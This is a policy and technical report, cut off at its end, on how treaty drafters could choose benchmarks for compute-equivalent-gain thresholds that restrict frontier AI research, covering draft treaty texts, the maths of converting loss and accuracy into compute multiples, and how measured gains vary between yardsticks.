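# Choosing Reference Benchmarks for Compute-Equivalent Thresholds on Restricted AI Research

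## What a compute-equivalent threshold is and why it needs a yardstick

A compute-equivalent threshold is used to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) research a treaty or law should restrict. Research into a technique is restricted if the technique improves a model as much as increasing its computing power by some multiple would. Several proposals to halt or slow the most advanced ("frontier") AI would limit research as well as computing power, which requires deciding what research to restrict.

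Computing power, or compute, is the easier of the two to limit. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over large amounts of data, and they measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The chips that do this work are expensive and come from very few factories, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding and counting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty based on limiting compute. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it by present methods. The agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring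 of runs above 10²² FLOP and supervision of every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

### Why a halt would restrict research too

A fixed compute cap becomes less effective over time because the performance achievable with a given amount of compute keeps rising. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that would escape supervision, need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes a secret run of that size impractical. After one year of progress at the estimated rate, the same chips could match the result of that run in about eight months, and after two years in under three.

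Nobody knows the rate well. Barnett (2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× a year in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A tenfold efficiency gain would let a run at the 10²⁴ limit match what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could achieve on the day the limit took effect. That gain would take about two years at the bottom of Barnett's range and just under seven months at the top. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

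Another option is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap does roughly this, requiring member states to review the limit at least once a year on the express understanding that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve. Scher and colleagues object that the cap would eventually have to cover household computers, which governments may be unable to monitor and, in their view, should not monitor anyway. They propose restricting research, though they concede that doing so is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Barnett is a little more guarded, saying that governments would likely need *some* limits on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months.

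### How existing drafts define the research

Article VIII of the MIRI agreement restricts training improvements that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose systems towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop them. It does not quantify "significantly" or "dramatically", or specify a test for either.

Another version of the treaty, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits the adverbs. Its *Article VIII* covers changes to frontier training methods that would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Read literally, this sets the threshold at any gain, so a training script that runs one per cent faster would count. *Article II* lists the methods, including network architectures, training algorithms and data curation, and excludes prompting because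 it does not change a model's parameters. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters offer the text as an illustration and disclaim expertise in international law.

Both versions would have a "Research Controls" division sort restricted research into monitored and banned kinds, answer researchers' questions about the boundary, and move it when conditions change. Scher and colleagues point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default and left the exceptions to a commission. The field changes so fast that there is a case for this much discretion. But every member state, including rivals, would appoint a representative to the division, and without a yardstick the representatives would have to negotiate each technique from scratch. A researcher with a new training method could not tell in advance whether it would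 be monitored or banned.

The compute-cap treaty also defines an "algorithmic improvement", as any advance that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that improves what AI can do. This definition also sets no minimum size for the improvement, and none of the treaty's articles restricts such improvements. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would consider limiting the publication of algorithms that make training much more efficient. It gives the transformer as an example but doesn't specify how large the efficiency gain would have to be.

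The newer texts also set no numerical threshold for the gain from a technique and name no benchmark on which to measure it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, repeats the 2025 wording. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), published in June, lists 28 ways to check compliance but takes no position on what the restrictions cover. Its one suggestion resembling a numerical rule is that an agreement might allow no more than 5% computer code in a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some level on benchmarks of AI research ability. This would restrict the model rather than measure the gain from a technique, and Scher specifies neither the level nor the benchmarks. Barnett, writing in August, also leaves aside the scope of research limits.

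The political proposals of late 2026 instead target a kind of AI system. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes American and British bills that do this. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar proposal, OpenAI's November call for limits on how far AI may surpass people.

### The rule and its four parts

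An effect-based rule replaces the adverbs in the drafts with a measurement. It restricts research into a technique if, at an agreed training scale, a standard method without the technique would need at least *k* times as much compute to reach the same score on an agreed test.

That multiple is the technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the same performance without the technique. Evaluators read it from a reference curve fitted to the standard method's scores at different levels of compute. If *k* is 2 and a new technique lets a model trained with 10²² FLOP match one trained with 3 × 10²² FLOP using the standard method, the CEG is 3 and the rule applies.

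Before anyone can run this calculation, the drafters have to fix four things. The first is the baseline recipe, the training method against which evaluators compare a new technique. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a whitelist that would limit monitored training runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement, and such a list would make a natural baseline. Whether the baseline stays frozen matters. If evaluators add each technique that passes, six successive improvements of 1.5× could each fall below a 2× threshold but together make training about eleven times as efficient, assuming their gains multiply.

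The threshold also needs a reference scale, the amount of training compute at which the comparison takes place. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Scher, found that several of the most consequential innovations give a different benefit at small scale than at large scale. But an agency that enforces a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP can hardly commission one to test a technique, so the reference scale will probably be below the scale that worries the drafters most.

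The gain threshold is the number *k*. At 10×, the transformer would have counted as unrestricted research, by Ho and colleagues' estimate. A threshold of 1.05× would restrict a lot of routine engineering, as well as some work whose apparent gain is only measurement noise.

The last part is the yardstick, the performance measure on which evaluators calculate the CEG, and it is the subject of this report. It determines what counts as an improvement, while the other three parts determine how strict and reliable the comparison is. The same technique can have a negligible CEG on one measure and a very large one on another.

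One objection to the whole approach is that effects come to light too late. MIRI put its main cap on compute because nobody knows what a model can do until after training it. A research rule based on effects has the same problem, since a researcher learns a technique's CEG by running the experiment. That experiment may also be small. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The rule therefore looks more workable as a test of whether people may publish a technique, scale it up or use it in a monitored run than as a way of stopping the first trial.

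### Three kinds of yardstick

The most basic candidate is loss, a language model's average error in predicting held-out text, meaning text it did not see in training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gave probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next, its error there is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and carries the same information. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing uniformly among eight words that include the correct one.

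A downstream suite is a collection of tasks, such as factual questions, mathematics problems and programming exercises. Evaluators give these tasks to the trained model, score its answers and average the results. A capability index refines this approach by using a statistical model of each benchmark's difficulty to estimate a single score from many benchmarks. Benchmarks of this kind become saturated over time, meaning that most models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates better models from worse ones.

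A dangerous-capability measure tests one narrow ability tied to a specific harm, rather than a model's general ability. For instance, it might test whether a model can exploit a software flaw or carry out AI research by itself.

These measures differ most visibly for post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on text. It includes fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Such methods can make a model far better at solving problems while barely improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a rule based only on loss could miss them. The MIRI drafters clearly want the restriction to cover post-training. *Article II* names it, and the notes to the agreement by Scher and colleagues extend the restriction to algorithms for running a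 finished model.

### What the rule is for

The right yardstick depends on what the drafters are trying to prevent, and people who favour research limits disagree about what that should be.

Some want to slow AI progress in general. MIRI gives the example of someone worried about job loss, who would hold AI at today's frontier because even a marginal improvement on current models could matter. Others fear a runaway, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models that process using growth economics. In the model, progress cannot keep accelerating through greater capability alone. It also needs efficiency gains, which act like population growth by increasing the number of automated researchers. A rule meant to prevent a runaway needs a broad yardstick, since the improvement could come from anywhere. If the rule counted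 only training compute, it would miss a technique that let finished models run on less compute, which would put more automated researchers to work but still have a CEG of 1.

MIRI's own, narrower purpose is to keep the compute cap meaningful. It openly describes the 10²⁴ limit as a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence within it using the algorithms and data available before the agreement. Research limits keep those conditions from changing. Small gains matter because they accumulate, and time matters too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between rival powers and finds that as compute grows, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner and leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is supportable only through month 18.9. A technique with a CEG of 2 helps such a project as much as doubling its training compute. Loss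 is an appealing measure for this purpose because the best-known formulas relating compute to performance predict it. But MIRI calls loss meaningless in itself until somebody ties it to real-world abilities, which it regards as a major challenge.

A third group cares about particular harms, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or the automation of AI research, so its yardstick has to be chosen to match the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola et al., 2026) does something similar for the limits that companies set on their own models. It derives the cyber and biological thresholds from expected damage, and the threshold for automated AI research from the observed rate of AI progress. A research rule built this way could clash with Article VIII. The 2025 text leaves research on specific applications unrestricted as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities, so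 a technique that only taught models to find software flaws would probably be unrestricted. On a yardstick that measures dangerous hacking capabilities, the same technique could show one of the largest gains on record.

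## How a test score is turned into a compute multiple

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. A model might gain ten points on a mathematics benchmark, gain ten points on a general-knowledge quiz or cut its perplexity by 10%, and the figures alone do not show which improvement is the largest. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to put such results in one unit, because it compared post-training methods that other researchers had tested on different benchmarks.

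### The four steps

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Train a model with the baseline recipe on compute *C* and record its score.
2. Train a model with the new technique on the same compute *C* and record its score.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* at which the baseline recipe would match the new technique's score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*. The result is the CEG.

Step 3 is the hard one because evaluators rarely have a baseline run with exactly the score they want. Instead, they train the baseline at several sizes and draw the reference curve through the results. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) joins neighbouring points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines for scores outside the range. Most researchers fit a formula to the points instead.

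Davidson and colleagues require the baseline runs to be compute-optimal, meaning that each run splits its compute between model size and amount of training text in the best way. If the large baseline models are badly trained, the reference curve is too flat and the CEG too high. They concluded that they had overestimated the CEG of one prompting method for this reason. The calculations below assume a fixed baseline recipe and no random variation between training runs.

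The multiple also depends on the unit of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested FlashAttention, a technique that reduces the time spent moving data around a chip. It cut the training time of their larger model from 484 minutes to 320 but hardly changed the number of operations, so its CEG was 1. A rule that counts FLOP would not restrict this research, although a secret project with a fixed stock of chips could use FlashAttention to do about 50% more training in the same time.

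### From loss to a multiple

For loss, the usual formula for the reference curve is

*L* = *E* + *B* × *C*^(−*a*)

Here *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is not perfectly predictable. *B* sets the height of the curve, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The difference *L* − *E* is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

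Suppose that at compute *C* the baseline has loss *L*₁ and the new technique has the lower loss *L*₂. The baseline's reducible loss is *L*₁ − *E* = *B* × *C*^(−*a*). It would match the new technique at compute *C′*, where *L*₂ − *E* = *B* × *C′*^(−*a*). Dividing one equation by the other removes *B* and leaves (*L*₁ − *E*)/(*L*₂ − *E*) = (*C′*/*C*)^*a*. Raising both sides to the power 1/*a* gives

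CEG = *C′*/*C* = ((*L*₁ − *E*)/(*L*₂ − *E*))^(1/*a*)

Since *a* is usually well below 1, the power 1/*a* is large, and small changes in loss become large multiples. Suppose *a* = 0.05, *E* = 1.9, and a technique lowers the loss from 2.40 to 2.39. The reducible loss falls by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.49. Raising 0.50/0.49 to the twentieth power gives about 1.5, so a drop of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to about 50% more compute. If *E* is 1.7 instead, the reducible loss falls from 0.70 to 0.69 and the CEG is about 1.33. A rule with a threshold of 1.4× would restrict the technique if *E* is 1.9 but permit it if *E* is 1.7, even though the models and test results are the same.

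Researchers do disagree about *E* by this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) lists published values from 1.68 to 2.01. Part of that spread reflects real differences in how predictable the text is, but two teams working from the same data still got 1.69 and 1.8. With the exponent held at 0.05, the two ends of the range would give the technique above compute multiples of 1.32× and 1.68×.

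In practice the disagreement should be smaller, because anyone who changes *E* has to refit the curve. With a higher *E*, the curve needs a larger exponent to fit the same measured points, and for small gains near those points the two changes largely cancel. They don't cancel when the evaluator has to extrapolate well beyond the largest baseline run.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, used the same formula to measure the harm from repeated training data. They filled a tenth of the training text with repeated documents and varied how often each one appeared. At the worst setting for each model, loss rose by only 1.0% to 4.2%, but the worst case for their largest model matched a clean run on 67% of the compute, a CEG of 0.67. Their fitted exponent was about 0.32, so an error of 1% in the reducible loss moves the CEG by about 3%.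 With an exponent of 0.05, the same error would move the CEG by about 22%. They fitted three constants to only six baseline runs and treat the exact multiples with caution.

Despite this fragility, converting loss to compute is useful because the same gap in loss represents different amounts of compute on different datasets and at different model sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) therefore reports compute ratios instead of raw differences in loss.

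### From accuracy to a multiple

The simplest reference curve for accuracy is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The CEG is then 10^(g/s), where g is the technique's gain in points and s is the number of points a tenfold increase adds. In one of Davidson and colleagues' cases, about 200 times more compute had raised a mathematics score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. An 8-point gain from a new technique was therefore equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

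If tenfold compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, a 3-point gain corresponds to a CEG of 10^(3/10), or about 2×. If tenfold compute adds only 2 points, the same gain corresponds to 10^(3/2), or about 32×. Uncertainty in the score also produces a wider range of CEGs on the second benchmark. If the true gain is between 2 and 4 points, the CEG is between 1.6× and 2.5× on the first benchmark and between 10× and 100× on the second.

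On any benchmark, the flatter the reference curve, the more compute a given change in score represents, and the more the conversion magnifies an error in the score. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high CEG may show only that extra compute does little to improve scores on that benchmark.

A straight line can't be right everywhere, because accuracy can't rise above 100% and rarely falls below the level of guessing. Many researchers therefore use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted one to the share of mathematics problems that a model solved as reinforcement learning went on:

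*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*s*)

*R*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the score is halfway between *R*₀ and *A*, and *s* sets the steepness. Rearranging gives (*C*/*C*ₘ)^*s* = (*R* − *R*₀)/(*A* − *R*). To find the CEG, evaluators calculate the right-hand side for the new technique's score and for the baseline's, divide the first by the second, and raise the result to the power 1/*s*.

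Suppose guessing on a test scores 25%, the ceiling is 90% and *s* is 0.5. The CEG for a three-point gain then depends on the starting score. It is about 1.4 for a move from 55% to 58%, but about 6.9 for a move from 85% to 88% or from 27% to 30%.

Evaluators can fit accuracy to compute directly, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) does. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an older two-stage method that predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. With that method, errors from both fits carry into the final estimate.

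### Scores the baseline never reaches

Sometimes the new technique beats every baseline run. Suppose it uses 10²² FLOP, the reference scale, and scores higher than the largest baseline run, which used 10²³ FLOP. The evaluators then know only that the CEG is above 10. Many of the figures Davidson and colleagues report are lower bounds of this kind, because the team worked from other people's results and could not train larger baselines.

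A lower bound is enough if it clears the threshold. Under a 2× rule, a CEG above 10 is clearly over the threshold, but a lower bound of 1.5 leaves the question open. Drafters can avoid inconclusive bounds by requiring a baseline run at *k* times the reference scale, where *k* is the gain threshold. If the new technique at 10²² FLOP does at least as well as the baseline at 2 × 10²² FLOP, its CEG is at least 2, and evaluators don't have to fit a curve. This requires a larger baseline run, though evaluators could reuse it for every technique they judge.

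Without such a run, they have to extrapolate, and the answer depends on the shape of the curve they assume. This can work well over short distances. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) of a training run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Extrapolation is harder to use near a ceiling. In one of their comparisons, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. On those curves, no amount of compute would take the old recipe to a score of 0.55, so the CEG of a model that reached that score would be undefined.

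But the ceiling depends on which curve is fitted. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both a sigmoid and a straight line to reinforcement-learning results, and both describe the observed range well. Only the sigmoid has a ceiling, so a score above that ceiling looks unreachable under the sigmoid but reachable with enough compute under the straight line.

A language model that can't run code or browse the web will fail tasks that need those tools, however much compute went into training it. Davidson and colleagues consider the CEG meaningless for such tasks and would prefer to compare one tool-using system with another. A rule needs a clause for these cases. Treating every undefined CEG as above the threshold is the cautious choice, but with a test of very long multiplications, it could restrict a change as minor as giving a model a calculator.

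### One yardstick, several answers

A technique's CEG may vary even on a single measure. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design it replaced. They trained both at a range of small sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and measured loss on the same text. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, they estimated that it was about 77 times as efficient.

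The transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with compute because its loss falls faster, with an exponent of about 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. Later refinements to the transformer barely changed its exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from those refinements as roughly constant.

To handle both cases, they replace the single number with a function, *f*(*C*). A model trained with the new method on compute *C*/*f*(*C*) performs as well as one trained with the old method on compute *C*. If *f* is constant, one measurement at any scale is enough, but otherwise a CEG has no meaning without a stated scale. Their exponents imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

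The *C* in *f*(*C*) is the baseline's compute, whereas the four steps above start from the new technique's compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also starts from the baseline, as do Sanderson and colleagues. The two conventions give the same multiple when *f* is constant, but can give very different ones when it isn't. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, a transformer needs roughly a seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained on 10¹⁶ FLOP, while an LSTM needs roughly fifteen times the compute to match a transformer trained on 10¹⁶ FLOP. A rule with a 10× threshold at a reference scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP would therefore permit the transformer if that scale refers to the LSTM's compute, but restrict it if it refers to the transformer's. If the purpose is to protect a cap on training runs, the new technique's compute is the better choice, because the cap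 would limit that run.

Extrapolating *f* is riskier still. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered, including the transformer, made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, shifts that estimate to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. In a newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho takes seriously the finding that gains depend on scale but calls the extrapolation heroic. Ho led the 2024 estimate that compute needs fall threefold each year.

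Sanderson and colleagues call a technique compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts performance at small scale but brings large benefits at larger scale. They tested several techniques on two small language models, measuring performance by loss. The techniques included sparse attention and multi-query attention, which both simplify how a transformer relates each word to the others; layer normalisation, which keeps the model's internal signals in a stable range; and rotary position embeddings, which encode word order.

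| Technique | CEG at about 50 million parameters | CEG at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first two techniques as compute-dependent and the others as compute-independent. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent techniques shrank noticeably. Under a 2× rule, the combination in the last row would count as restricted research on the smaller model but not on the larger one.

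The figures for the two attention techniques also look doubtful. In the larger model, both finished with a lower loss than the baseline, so the paper's own procedure should give them a CEG of at least 1. Even at face value, the figures show only a disadvantage disappearing, not yet a gain. For large gains at scale, Sanderson and colleagues rely on published results, including an estimate of 20× to 50× for the transformer. Josephson (2025), one of the team, acknowledges in a summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the experiments used small models and measured only loss.

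Other work also finds that compute multiples change with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports gains over an ordinary transformer that rise with compute, the largest reaching 1.55× at 10²⁰ FLOP. That gain is below a 2× threshold at 10²⁰ FLOP but might reach it at 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. One found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that the gain grows with scale. The article also cites evidence that filtering training data helps less as compute increases.

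Forethought concludes that a compute cap may depend less on research limits than its supporters think, because techniques that help only at large scale can't help under a cap. That seems right for training methods judged by loss. Forethought is much less sure about reinforcement learning, where it finds no clean measurements of how gains vary with compute.

An agency would still want to know which techniques become powerful near the cap, and it can't learn that from one small test. Two or three tests at increasing scales would at least show whether the CEG is rising. Josephson suspects that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are large enough to identify the promising techniques.

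### What a yardstick needs

A good benchmark has a steep reference curve at the reference scale and little noise. Drafters can judge the two together by comparing the error in the score with the number of points the baseline gains when its compute rises by the threshold multiple. Under a 2× rule, doubling the compute adds about 3 points on a benchmark where a tenfold increase adds 10, and only 0.6 points where a tenfold increase adds 2. A test of 1,000 questions on which models score around 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points for each model. That error is tolerable on the steeper benchmark, at least for gains well away from the threshold. On the flatter one, cutting the error to 0.3 points would take nearly 28,000 questions.

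The curve should also be smooth. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains how all-or-nothing scoring can prevent this. If a task has *r* steps and the model completes each one with probability *q*, its chance of completing the whole task is *q*^*r*. On a ten-step task, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the score from 0.1% to 0.6%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the score from 11% to 35%. Evaluators who award marks for each step would see steady progress in both cases. The curve should never turn downwards, either. On one dataset, Davidson and colleagues found that a larger baseline model did worse than a smaller one, and their method returned a meaningless CEG of 0.05 for a technique that raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

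The test should leave room above and below the baseline's score, so that neither that score nor the new technique's falls on a flat end of the curve. If the baseline recipe and reference scale are fixed, the baseline's score won't change, and drafters can choose a test that places it near the middle. But permitted techniques will accumulate, and anyone who tests a new technique on top of them will get scores closer and closer to the maximum.

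Finally, the score has to be relevant to what the rule is meant to prevent. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything, whereas many techniques improve it at one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues caution that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. This requirement can conflict with the others. A test of whether a model can carry out AI research by itself may measure exactly what the drafters are worried about, but it will be useless at the reference scale if every model small enough to train for the comparison scores zero.

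## How much the measured gain of one technique varies between yardsticks

The same technique can show no gain on one test and a gain of more than a thousandfold on another. Most examples in the table below come from a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues, which converted published results for post-training methods into CEGs. The last row comes from *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), in which Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI did the same for reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering.

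| Technique | CEG on a yardstick where it helps little | CEG on a yardstick where it helps a lot |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (training on human demonstrations and preferences) | 1 on many language benchmarks | Over 130 on three language benchmarks; over 3,900 on following instructions |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM | Over 67 on MATH and OCWCourses |
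| The same, with majority voting | About 6 on GSM8K | Over 2,000 on MATH and OCWCourses |
| Toolformer (training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | 1 on translation | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| Text retrieval | About 1 on Curation Corpus and LAMBADA | Over 43 on WikiText-103 |
| Reasoning training with longer thinking | About 1 on a tenth of benchmarks | About 9 on GPQA Diamond; up to about 100 in other comparisons |

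A 10× threshold would permit all of these techniques if their gains were measured on the yardsticks in the middle column. It would restrict all of them if the right-hand yardsticks were used, except reasoning training, whose gain on GPQA Diamond falls just short of 10×.

InstructGPT has one of the widest spreads in measured gain. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then used reinforcement learning to bring its answers closer to those that people preferred. In human judges' comparisons, fine-tuning helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and reinforcement learning then added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two to get a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 3,900, but they consider this too optimistic because the training optimised for exactly what the judges scored. On three tests of truthfulness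 and summarising, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, which puts the CEG above 130. On many other language benchmarks, there was little or no gain.

Data cleaning produced large gains on hard tests and small gains on easy ones, although the review's summary describes the gains as large in mathematics and small in science. Google researchers fine-tuned PaLM, a large language model, on scientific papers, using a cleaning process that preserved the mathematical notation. On the two hardest tests, MATH (competition problems) and OCWCourses (university coursework), the fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat the original with 540 billion, so the CEG is above 67. The CEG is below 9 on GSM8K, which is also a mathematics test but consists of school-level word problems, and on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On both, a fine-tuned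 model with 62 billion parameters fell slightly short of the 540-billion original.

Those two bounds don't depend on a fitted curve, so they are more trustworthy than the highest estimates in the review. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute and got a gain of 1,700 for fine-tuning on MATH. With majority voting, where the model submits its most common answer after many attempts at each question, they got 1.2 million. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. The two bounds also start from models of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap between them.

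Measured gains also vary between texts when the yardstick is loss. Text retrieval, which lets a model look up similar passages while it predicts the next word, was worth over 43 times the compute on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, between 8 and 17 times on web text, and almost nothing on Curation Corpus. All three results are perplexities, so a rule that specifies "loss" without naming the text doesn't determine which gain applies. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* deals with this by fitting a separate reference curve and reporting a separate compute ratio for each dataset.

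Many of Davidson and colleagues' figures are lower bounds, so the true spread may be wider than the table shows. But researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best, which inflates the high figures. The Toolformer figures have a further weakness because they compare models from different families, which differ in more than tool use.

### Reasoning training

Ho and Berg fitted a sigmoid to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different amounts of pre-training compute. They then paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from and used the curve to calculate the CEG. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a CEG of about 9× over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. These reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts.

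Across model pairs and tests, the CEGs ranged from about 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a large thinking allowance, had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics contest, as on GPQA Diamond. CEGs also differed between mathematics tests. OpenAI's models had a higher CEG on Mock AIME than on the hardest MATH problems, while the Claude models had a higher CEG on MATH. Drafters therefore can't correct for a lenient benchmark by dividing its results by a fixed number.

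Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on each benchmark in Epoch AI's collection. Reasoning models scored essentially no higher on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. Scores barely differed on a creative-writing test and on GeoBench, in which a model must work out where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks use tasks with definite, easily checked answers, which suit reasoning training best, so the share of all tasks with no gain is probably higher than a tenth.

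The absolute multiples are shaky, for several reasons:

- **Thinking time.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to training and half to extra thinking.
- **Guessed pairs.** They had to infer which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. OpenAI's o3 may descend from GPT-4.1 and not GPT-4o, and the Claude estimates assume that 3.7 Sonnet is just 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.
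- **An impure reference curve.** Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute. This can make compute look more effective than it was, and so make the CEG too low.

The fourfold difference between Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond is more reliable than either multiple, because both multiples come from the same pair of models with the same thinking allowance. A rule would also need to specify that allowance. Otherwise, a training method's CEG would change with a setting that anyone can adjust after training.

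### Data and optimisers

There is less evidence on how much the gains from changes to pre-training vary between yardsticks. Gundlach and colleagues tested optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, and found that the better choice gave a CEG of less than 2×. An optimiser doesn't obviously favour one subject over another, so its CEG probably varies less between tests than that of a tool or a specialised dataset, but their experiments can't confirm this because they measured only loss.

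Better training data may improve some scores much more than others. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and proposes measuring its share with ablation experiments, which change one ingredient at a time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, adds that the improvement from better data probably appears on benchmarks and in practical use but not in perplexity.

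The essay's example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay divides this saving of about 600× into factors of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient software and 8× from data. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from a selected collection of educational pages. The 8× is a guess by someone who disclaims expertise, and nobody in this example measured how the same change in data affects perplexity. Training the same model separately on each dataset, then scoring both versions on the tasks and on perplexity, would measure the gain on each yardstick fairly cheaply.

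### Rates for the whole field

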